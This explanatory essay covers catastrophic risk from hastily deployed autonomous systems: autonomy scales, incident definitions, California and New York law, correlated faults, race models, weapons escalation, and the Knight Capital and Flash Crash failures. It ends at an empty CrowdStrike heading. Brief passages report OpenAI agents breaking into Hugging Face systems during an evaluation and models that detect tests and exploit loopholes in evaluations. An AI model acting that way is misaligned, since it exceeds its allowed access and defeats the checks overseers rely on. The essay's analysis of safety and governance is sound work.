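# Catastrophic risk from hastily deployed autonomous systems, and how to govern it before harm occurs

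## What are autonomous systems, hasty deployment and catastrophe?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Trading programs have worked this way on stock exchanges for decades, and driverless cars now do so on public roads. The newest autonomous systems are AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account, to pursue a goal over many steps.

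Autonomous systems act quickly and don't need anyone to watch them, which makes them both useful and worrying. Some researchers and lawmakers argue that companies are putting them to use too fast, and that this could cause harm on the scale of a major industrial disaster or well beyond it, though not necessarily human extinction. Critics answer that the danger is speculative, or that discussing it distracts from harm AI already causes. The dispute is partly about definitions, because "autonomous", "deploy" and "catastrophe" each have a narrow and a wide sense, and the choice between them changes which events count as evidence.

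### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Even "AI agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that OpenAI defines agents by whether they accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic defines them by whether the model directs its own process and tool use. The term can cover both a program that calls one tool and a program that pursues an objective through many steps. Users can be confused too. In an experiment that Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent, which is a serious problem if human takeover is the main safeguard.

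A scale describes autonomy better than a yes-or-no definition, and engineers have long used scales. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history, then adopts a newer scale made for AI agents by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the user's remaining role.

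Take a programmer who wants to repair a fault in her company's billing software, and keep the model and its tools the same throughout.

- Level 1, operator: she writes the repair herself, and the agent suggests how to finish a line of code.
- Level 2, collaborator: she and the agent draw up a plan and divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and writes the repair, stopping to ask what she prefers. She can pause it and request changes, but she no longer edits its work directly.
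- Level 4, approver: the agent does everything alone except for a few risky steps fixed in advance, such as changing the live customer database, for which it needs her permission.
- Level 5, observer: the agent works through a list of faults overnight, for hours, and she can only monitor what it does.

The model is the same from the first line to the last. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. A company that runs an agent at level 5 has therefore chosen to do so, and one can ask whether it chose carefully.

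They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little damage. The worrying combination is wide access with little supervision. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief about who should pay when agents cause harm, includes access in its own five levels by considering whether the agent works in a closed system or on the open web.

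One weakness of all such scales is that they rate how a system is designed rather than how people use it. If the programmer clicks "approve" forty times a day without reading, her agent operates close to level 5 even though it is designed for level 4.

### Deployment starts before release

In everyday use, deployment means release to customers. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it similarly in its glossary, as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

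An autonomous system is deployed once its actions can have real effects, which may be long before any customer uses it. A developer that runs an agent on its own code has deployed it, since the agent can delete files, leak secrets or alter software that the developer's staff rely on. A test connected to live networks is also deployment, even if the people running it consider it an exercise, because the agent can affect real machines. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Internal use may be riskier than public release. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's record of a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, includes the claim that dangerous behaviour often first appears during internal use. This is expert opinion rather than a count of incidents,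 but it is plausible because developers use their newest models before anyone else does.

California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models, obliges large developers to assess and manage the risk from internal use of their models. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The statute uses "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party, and excludes access whose main purpose is development or evaluation, so that definition read alone could suggest that the law doesn't cover internal use.

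### What makes deployment hasty

Deployment is hasty when a system is put into use before it has been adequately tested, or before anyone can adequately monitor it or stop it. The time spent on development is a poor guide to haste. A company can release a small repair within a day at very little risk if it has tested the repair and can undo it. Another company might spend two years on a system and still deploy it hastily, by connecting it to a power grid with no means of shutting it off.

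Testing falls behind deployment when a system is used in conditions nobody tested, and more time for testing does not always fix this. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

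Monitoring and stopping can be put as simple arithmetic. If a faulty system takes harmful actions at a steady rate, then

harmful actions = rate × (time to notice + time to stop).

Suppose an agent pays 50 invoices a minute, and staff need 30 minutes to notice that the payments are wrong and another 10 to cut off its access. By then it has made 2,000 wrong payments. A clerk with the same misunderstanding, paying one invoice every two minutes, would have made 20. Deploying the agent under the same procedures would therefore be hasty, even if they are adequate for the clerk.

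Whether a deployment is hasty has to depend on the stakes, because no test covers everything and every deployment would otherwise count as hasty. An untested agent that sorts holiday photographs can do little harm even if nobody checks it for a week, while an agent that controls medicine doses can do a great deal in a minute. This is why engineers favour staged deployment, in which they release a system to a small share of users or places first and widen the release only as evidence of safety accumulates. This keeps the possible harm small while people know least about the system.

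### From hazard to disaster

Reports of AI going wrong cover events that vary widely in seriousness. The most widely used vocabulary for sorting them comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed the definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, after reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. The definitions mainly distinguish potential harm (a hazard) from actual harm (an incident).

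Imagine an AI agent that controls the chlorine dosing in a town's water supply. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, so one exists as soon as the agent controls the valves with no upper limit on the dose. If the agent orders ten times the normal amount and an engineer happens to see the order and cancels it, that is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. Near misses count as hazards under the OECD scheme. If the dose goes out and a dozen people fall ill, that is an incident, because the system has directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If one of them dies or suffers serious harm to health, it is a serious incident. It becomes a disaster when it disrupts the functioning of the community and may test or exceed the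 community's capacity to cope with its own resources, for example if the town has no drinking water for weeks and its hospital is full.

Two features of this scheme matter a good deal for autonomous systems. First, serious harm to one person's health is enough to make an incident serious, which is far below what most people would call a catastrophe. Second, whether an event becomes a disaster depends on who is harmed as well as on the event itself. The same overdose might overwhelm a small town but barely strain a large city with a second reservoir. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the source, and it lowers the toll even when prevention fails.

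The OECD's requirement of actual harm works less well for AI agents. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and moves through another company's servers without damaging anything, the OECD's definition counts this as a hazard, not an incident. Most people who run computer systems would find that odd. The Future Society notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near-harm as well as harm. A more useful definition for agents would fall between these two, counting an event as an incident if a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A successful escape would then be an incident even if nobody got hurt, and a blocked attempt would be a near miss.

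### Where the law draws the line

California and New York both define catastrophic risk in law, using numerical thresholds. New York's RAISE Act covers much the same ground as California's SB 53, and the bill that amended it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a different concept, "systemic risk", in Article 3(65).

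| Law | Term | Size of harm | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion | A single incident, to which a frontier model materially contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading control |
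| New York, RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Catastrophic risk | The same | The same |
| European Union, AI Act (2024) | Systemic risk | No number: a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and able to spread at scale along the value chain |

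Legislators chose the American figures, which don't mark a natural boundary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the current threshold, even if nobody died.

The conditions in the last column exclude more cases than the numerical thresholds do. Both states' laws cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, so a trading program or a driverless car would normally fall outside them. The laws also require the harm to come from listed kinds of conduct. Suppose that the chlorine agent runs on a frontier model and poisons 60 people by mistake. That is enough people to meet the threshold, but the agent did not carry out a cyberattack or evade anyone's control. It is also doubtful that the same mistake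 by a human would count as murder or assault, because those crimes usually require intent or something close to it. A plain accident, the harm one would most expect from haste, may therefore not be a "catastrophic risk" under either statute.

Another difficulty is that neither statute defines "single incident." If just over 5,000 copies of one agent share a fault and each destroys $200,000 worth of records, the total passes a billion dollars, and a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or thousands. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many copies fail together because of a shared fault. The OECD's wording handles such cases better. Perset and Aranda wrote "event, circumstance or series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one.

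A plainer definition is better than any of the three for judging whether haste is dangerous. A catastrophe is harm on the order of dozens or more deaths, or a billion dollars or more, but short of human extinction, however it comes about.

### Existential risk and slow harm

That definition has an upper and a lower limit. If the chlorine agent were moved from a town to a city of several million people, and its overdose killed 300 of them before anyone shut the valves, that would be a catastrophe by any standard. But the city would recover. Engineers would flush the pipes, courts would award damages, and other cities would take the controls away from their own agents. An existential risk threatens to end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, which would leave no chance to learn from the event. This difference matters for policy because damages and accident investigations only work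 if people are left to pay and investigate.

Suppose instead that the agent works perfectly for fifteen years. The engineers who used to set the doses retire, nobody trains replacements, and water quality slips a little in hundreds of towns where no one can tell. The extra illness might eventually exceed the toll in the city, but it has no date or single cause, so a statute that counts single incidents would not cover it. Feng and colleagues list the gradual loss of human skill among the harms of autonomous AI, alongside immediate ones such as scams and leaks of private information. The experts whom The Future Society convened disagreed about whether a diffuse effect like mass job loss should count as an incident at all. Slow harm can be worse than a catastrophe, and it calls for different remedies. The two can also combine, because a town without engineers will take much longer to notice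 when the agent does fail.

Three legal instruments address the sudden kind of harm without relying on extinction scenarios. Liability makes those responsible for harm pay for it, either because they failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or regardless of how careful they were (strict liability). Certification is a finding, by the maker or an outside body, that a system meets a stated standard, and a law can require it before deployment. Incident reporting means telling an authority or other companies what went wrong, so they can act before the same fault does greater damage elsewhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require it for certain events.

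## How can fast deployment turn a fault into a large-scale harm?

Companies often release faulty products, and most of the faults do little harm. Anyone who claims that hasty deployment could cause a catastrophe has to explain how a fault can go from producing one bad output to causing dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The explanation has six premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

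| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Companies release systems with faults that their tests did not find | Failures in use, in systems that had passed their tests |
| Many copies share the same fault | Copies, or rival products, that go wrong on the same inputs |
| The systems act faster than people can intervene | Measured times to notice and stop a failure, set against the rate of damage |
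| They act on other systems that cannot absorb a failure | A map of what depends on what, and trials of how far a failure spreads |
| Competition rewards the firm that releases first | Firms that cut testing because a rival moved, and would not have done so otherwise |
| Dependence makes withdrawal costly | Operators that kept a system they knew to be faulty because they could not manage without it |

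Competition and dependence explain why a company would release a faulty system and then leave it running, but neither is necessary to the argument, since a careless company with no rivals could cause the same accident. The premise about absorbing failures is essential. If 10,000 agents make wrong payments and the bank reverses them all the next morning, there has been no catastrophe. That premise is also the weakest of the six because it has the least evidence relative to its importance.

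### Faults that pass the tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of the programs from 69 attempts with different combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. On a million random cases, 21 of those 48 failed at least once, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

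This is roughly what we would expect from probability. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 has a 98% chance of getting through 200 random tests unnoticed. A tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. Ron and colleagues could run a million tests because a reference program supplied the right answers, but nobody has such a program for an agent that answers email or runs a warehouse.

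The premise about hidden faults is therefore the easiest to accept, though it doesn't say how serious the faults are.

### Many copies, one fault

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one agent. Each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and each failure causes $100,000 in damage.

If the copies fail independently, about one fails each day. Some days have no failures and some have two or three, but ten or more copies would fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. The company loses around $100,000 a day, which it can plan for.

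Now suppose the copies share a fault that makes them all fail when a certain trigger occurs, perhaps a date that the software misreads. The trigger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day. The average is still one failure a day, but now all 10,000 copies fail at once, about once in 27 years, and do a billion dollars of damage. Until then the company's record looks excellent. It has a 69% chance of getting through its first ten years without a single failure, whereas a company with independent faults would have had about 3,650 failures in that time.

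Staged deployment reduces the loss in proportion to the number of copies running. If only 1% are running when the trigger occurs, 100 fail instead of 10,000, and the damage is $10 million. But this only helps if the trigger occurs during that first stage. The chance of that in a one-month stage is 0.3%, and running more copies wouldn't raise it, because the same event triggers the fault in all of them. Starting small therefore works well against a wrong setting that causes trouble within hours, but poorly against a fault with a rare trigger. For that kind of fault, the company would do better to permanently limit how many of its agents run the same version.

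That only works if different versions have different faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared suppliers and designs. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

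Studies of forecasting have found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is expected, because an event that surprises one well-informed forecaster will tend to surprise the others. Copies of a single model add even less independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies in a simulated prediction market had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another's work may be getting much less protection than it thinks.

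The missile programs come closer to a real engineering failure. Had the 48 programs failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of the million cases, but they did so on 429. Many of the faulty programs had made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Variety still helped when Ron and colleagues had programs vote in threes, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But voting corrects a mistake only when one program makes it alone, so the worst trio still failed on 419 cases where at least two of its members went wrong together.

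### From a failure to actual harm

As with the wrongly paid invoices, the harm is the rate of damage multiplied by the time people take to detect and stop the failure. The trading firm Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute during a failure in 2012. At that rate, a company would lose a billion dollars in about 100 minutes, but only about $100 million if it could detect and stop the failure in ten minutes.

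Harm rarely accumulates at a constant rate. A trading firm eventually runs out of money, while a failing power grid can shed customers faster as the failure spreads. Detection time also varies, and large accidents may be detected sooner. People will notice quickly if 10,000 copies fail at once, but one copy that gets one payment in fifty wrong may go unnoticed for months.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure does any harm. Their Bayesian model, which a company could update as it gathers evidence, is

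expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

Here P(F) is the chance of failure, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure becomes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. A runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores, which measure how far the system decides alone, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people notice that it has failed. Because A is the highest score, an easy override doesn't compensate for slow detection.

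Their worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. Its model decides 3% of them wrongly, and each wrong decision that takes effect costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of the wrong decisions take effect, and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of them, 15% take effect, and the loss falls to $225,000. The reviewers cost $100,000, so the lender is $950,000 better off with the same model.

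Srivastava and Sah assume these numbers and leave measuring them to later work. To estimate the middle term, a researcher would need to know how many failures people caught before harm occurred, and the best source is the operators' own logs. They also conclude that spending on oversight brings a better return than spending on accuracy in highly automated systems. That doesn't follow from the formula, because halving either probability halves the loss, so the better investment is whichever probability costs less to halve. Oversight is probably the better investment where a company has never spent money on it.

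Average loss is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. The company with independent faults and the company with a shared fault have the same expected loss of $100,000 a day, but only the shared fault can cause a billion dollars of damage in one day.

Two further assumptions may be wrong. One is that automation does not affect the chance of failure, but Srivastava and Sah concede that a firm that automates heavily may also test less. The other is that harm requires a failure, which some researchers who study industrial accidents have denied since the 1980s.

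### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will eventually have a catastrophic accident however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that operators did not plan and cannot follow as they happen. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance passes quickly from one part to the next with no slack in which to catch it.

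A town's waterworks could have both properties. One agent schedules maintenance and takes a chlorine sensor offline for cleaning. Another agent controls the dose, reads zero from the sensor, and adds more chlorine. Nothing has broken, and both agents have done what their designers asked. An engineer has time to test and drain the treated water if it sits in a tank for a day, but not if it flows straight to people's homes.

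Reorganising the waterworks may not help. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises the theory, spreading control out loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising control reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. An organisation can't spread control out and centralise it at the same time. Perrow did put some disasters down to serious failures of management, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, and did not consider those normal in this sense.

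Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues replied by studying organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents, including nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits of these high-reliability organisations:

- They study every near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
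- They seek several interpretations of anything odd, from people with different training.
- They keep a small group watching how the whole operation behaves.
- They practise improvising, so that a surprise doesn't paralyse them.
- They let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations.

The US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers, which carry an autonomous defence system, after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board.

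Perrow's view implies that a slower release only postpones the accident, and that the remedy is to loosen the coupling or leave the system unconnected. His critics, the reliability researchers, argue that people can run dangerous systems safely, but only with habits that take a long time to build. A company that replaces its model every few months would keep losing the experience those habits depend on. Neither view is easy to refute, because a follower of Perrow can attribute any good record to luck, and the reliability researchers chose organisations whose records were already good.

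Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, agree with Perrow that an accident can happen when no component has failed, but argue that the famous disasters were foreseeable. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the weakness in the rubber seals before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Before the fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing, under commercial pressure, told regulators that a new subsystem on the plane had already been proven in a military tanker, but did not tell pilots about important differences.

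This account of how haste does harm is more convincing because it explains why a warning inside the company may not be enough. The phrase "normalization of deviance" also comes from research on *Challenger*, and describes how a shortcut comes to seem normal each time it doesn't end in disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers, who lack the safety norms that older industries built over decades, often after accidents.

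None of this shows that today's AI agents are tightly coupled to anything important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the actual interactions. Most systems have buffers. Banks can reverse payments, software teams can restore yesterday's files, and a pharmacist can refuse a strange prescription. Anyone making the argument has to identify a place where the buffer is missing or too slow, and show that a company is putting an agent there.

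Dietterich gives the example of face-recognition software that helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants at 15 public events, but also raised 2,451 false alarms. That may be tolerable if officers have time to check each alarm. An officer with the same software in her body camera would have no time to check if she were facing someone she believed to be armed. Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable.

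### Pressure to release, and to keep running

Economists have built formal models of why a firm might develop a dangerous technology faster than it would like. In the best-known early model, which Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, each competitor chooses a level of safety once, and more safety means slower development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that only the winner's safety level determines whether disaster follows. Each competitor cuts safety to improve its chance of winning.

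Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms watch each other and change their minds. The model makes these assumptions:

- Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and development costs nothing.
- Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed.
- There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Beyond that point both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and the risk may grow with the distance.
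- A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Each firm cares only about its own profits.

The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Their choice depends on λ, a measure of the chance of disaster per unit of time in a race.

If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and the firms cannot sustain pacing. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together, and the risk is too small to outweigh it. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not. This higher cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets from its own speed when its rival's speed is fixed. Between the two cutoffs, either outcome can persist.

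Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and λ = 0.9 falls in the middle range. If a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens, it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, and so does the rival, although both would earn more if both paced.

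Secrecy makes this worse. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. For risks in the middle range that stay below the higher cutoff, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. This is a reason to want developers to disclose what they run internally.

In the model, a high risk restrains the firms because a disaster destroys both firms' profits. That restraint may be weaker for the catastrophes at issue here, since an accident that kills 60 strangers might cost the firms very little. For a firm that counts only its own profits, such an accident is equivalent to a low λ, where racing prevails. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of losses to society.

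Other models are even more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes everything and disaster strikes winner and loser alike, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect each firm's decision to wait or deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, allows one firm's restraint to lead the other to hold back. Their assumption that only two firms compete may also be optimistic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

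A model's results depend on its assumptions, so experiments are a useful check. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step. An unsafe choice moved her one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it also raised her chance of a setback if she won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on her group.

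The two researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The rival's last move did predict them, and in the fullest statistical models, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Falling behind, the effect in the paper's title, was statistically significant in only one of those two models. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns are weaker evidence. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

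The claim that dependence makes withdrawal costly is plausible but has little systematic evidence. After the 737 MAX crashes, the whole fleet stayed grounded for well over a year. This shows that withdrawal is possible even when it is very expensive, though it happened only after people had died. Airlines also had other aircraft and crews who could fly them, whereas a town that has let its water engineers go has no such fallback. If adoption is slow enough to manage, as some critics hold, operators will have time to maintain a fallback.

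### When automated systems react to each other

Large-scale harm can also start with interactions between systems, rather than a fault in one of them. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market began reacting to each other and prices rose, although nobody had coordinated the algorithms. Each algorithm could have passed its own tests. The paper also cites simulations in which language models sharing a fishery or a pasture interacted in ways that depleted it faster, until the whole system collapsed. The 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading programs reacted to one another within minutes, shows that such interactions can be fast and large.

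The gravest form of this risk involves weapons. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait, and each lets its defensive systems return fire without human approval. One system mistakes a stray drone for an attack and shoots. The other navy's system detects real gunfire and fires back, and the first responds in turn. Neither side has chosen to start a battle, but if each reply takes five seconds and commanders need ten minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt, the systems could exchange 120 replies before the order is given.

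Good organisation helps less here than it did on the Aegis cruisers. A navy can make itself highly reliable, but it can't test its software against an enemy's, because both sides keep theirs secret. No authority can halt two navies the way an exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

The argument rests on strong assumptions. Both governments must have delegated the decision to fire, and their weapons must arrive quickly and not run out. Most ships don't carry enough ammunition for 120 exchanges. An uncrewed system also has less reason to fire first, since nobody aboard would die if it were hit. The evidence so far is mostly analogy. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflict zones but not widely.

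Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

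The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, agreed only to give a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

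Even a binding instrument might not address escalation. The conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit or regulate under international humanitarian law. That law mainly protects civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, so a defensive system that fired only on warships could comply with it and still start a battle. The Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects comes closer to addressing escalation. But two navies' systems can each behave predictably in their own trials and still interact in ways that neither navy foresaw.

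## What happened when earlier automated systems failed at speed?

Automated systems caused large accidents long before AI agents existed, and investigators have reconstructed some of those accidents almost second by second. Of the four discussed here, two happened on American financial markets, one hit office computers around the world, and one ran for years inside the Australian welfare system.

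### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took in orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges without anyone approving them. On August 1, 2012, SMARS received 212 small orders from customers and made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. By the end Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of those positions.

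The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. The order attributes the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

That code, called Power Peg, sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had nothing to make it stop. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open, and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The new code should have replaced the old code on eight servers, but a technician missed one. When the exchange's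 program opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Knight had installed the code a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. This staged deployment didn't catch the fault because only orders that used the switch could trigger it, and those weren't due to arrive until August 1.

Other checks could have caught the error. No second technician reviewed the installation. From about 8 a.m. that day, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. SMARS didn't compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't show what the limit was.

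Senior staff saw the account growing as soon as the market opened. They couldn't tell where the shares were coming from and had no procedure for when to disconnect, so they looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

Knight bore most of the recorded loss, but other investors were also affected. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have, and some got better ones.

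### The Flash Crash, May 2010

Knight's program was broken. The program at the centre of the Flash Crash did what its user had set it to do.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts using human traders and programs that took price into account, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarises the official report.

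The 9% rule created a feedback loop. If the market trades 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 9,000. If traders then pass those contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 200,000, the target rises to 18,000, although nobody new wants to buy. Something close to this happened when high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the early contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

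At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

Meanwhile, safeguards contributed to a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far. Each pause made sense for the firm that designed it, but when many firms paused at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids of a penny, and some orders to buy were matched with offers of $100,000. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the futures and stock market regulators, counts over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening.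 FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that they let trades at less extreme prices stand, so an investor whose shares sold at half their value had to bear the loss.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. Their early analysis fed into the official report, so the paper and the report aren't fully independent. They also thought that such events probably do little lasting damage to markets' ability to allocate money and risk. The main indices were down about 4% before the plunge and closed down about 3%.

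### CrowdStrike, July 2024

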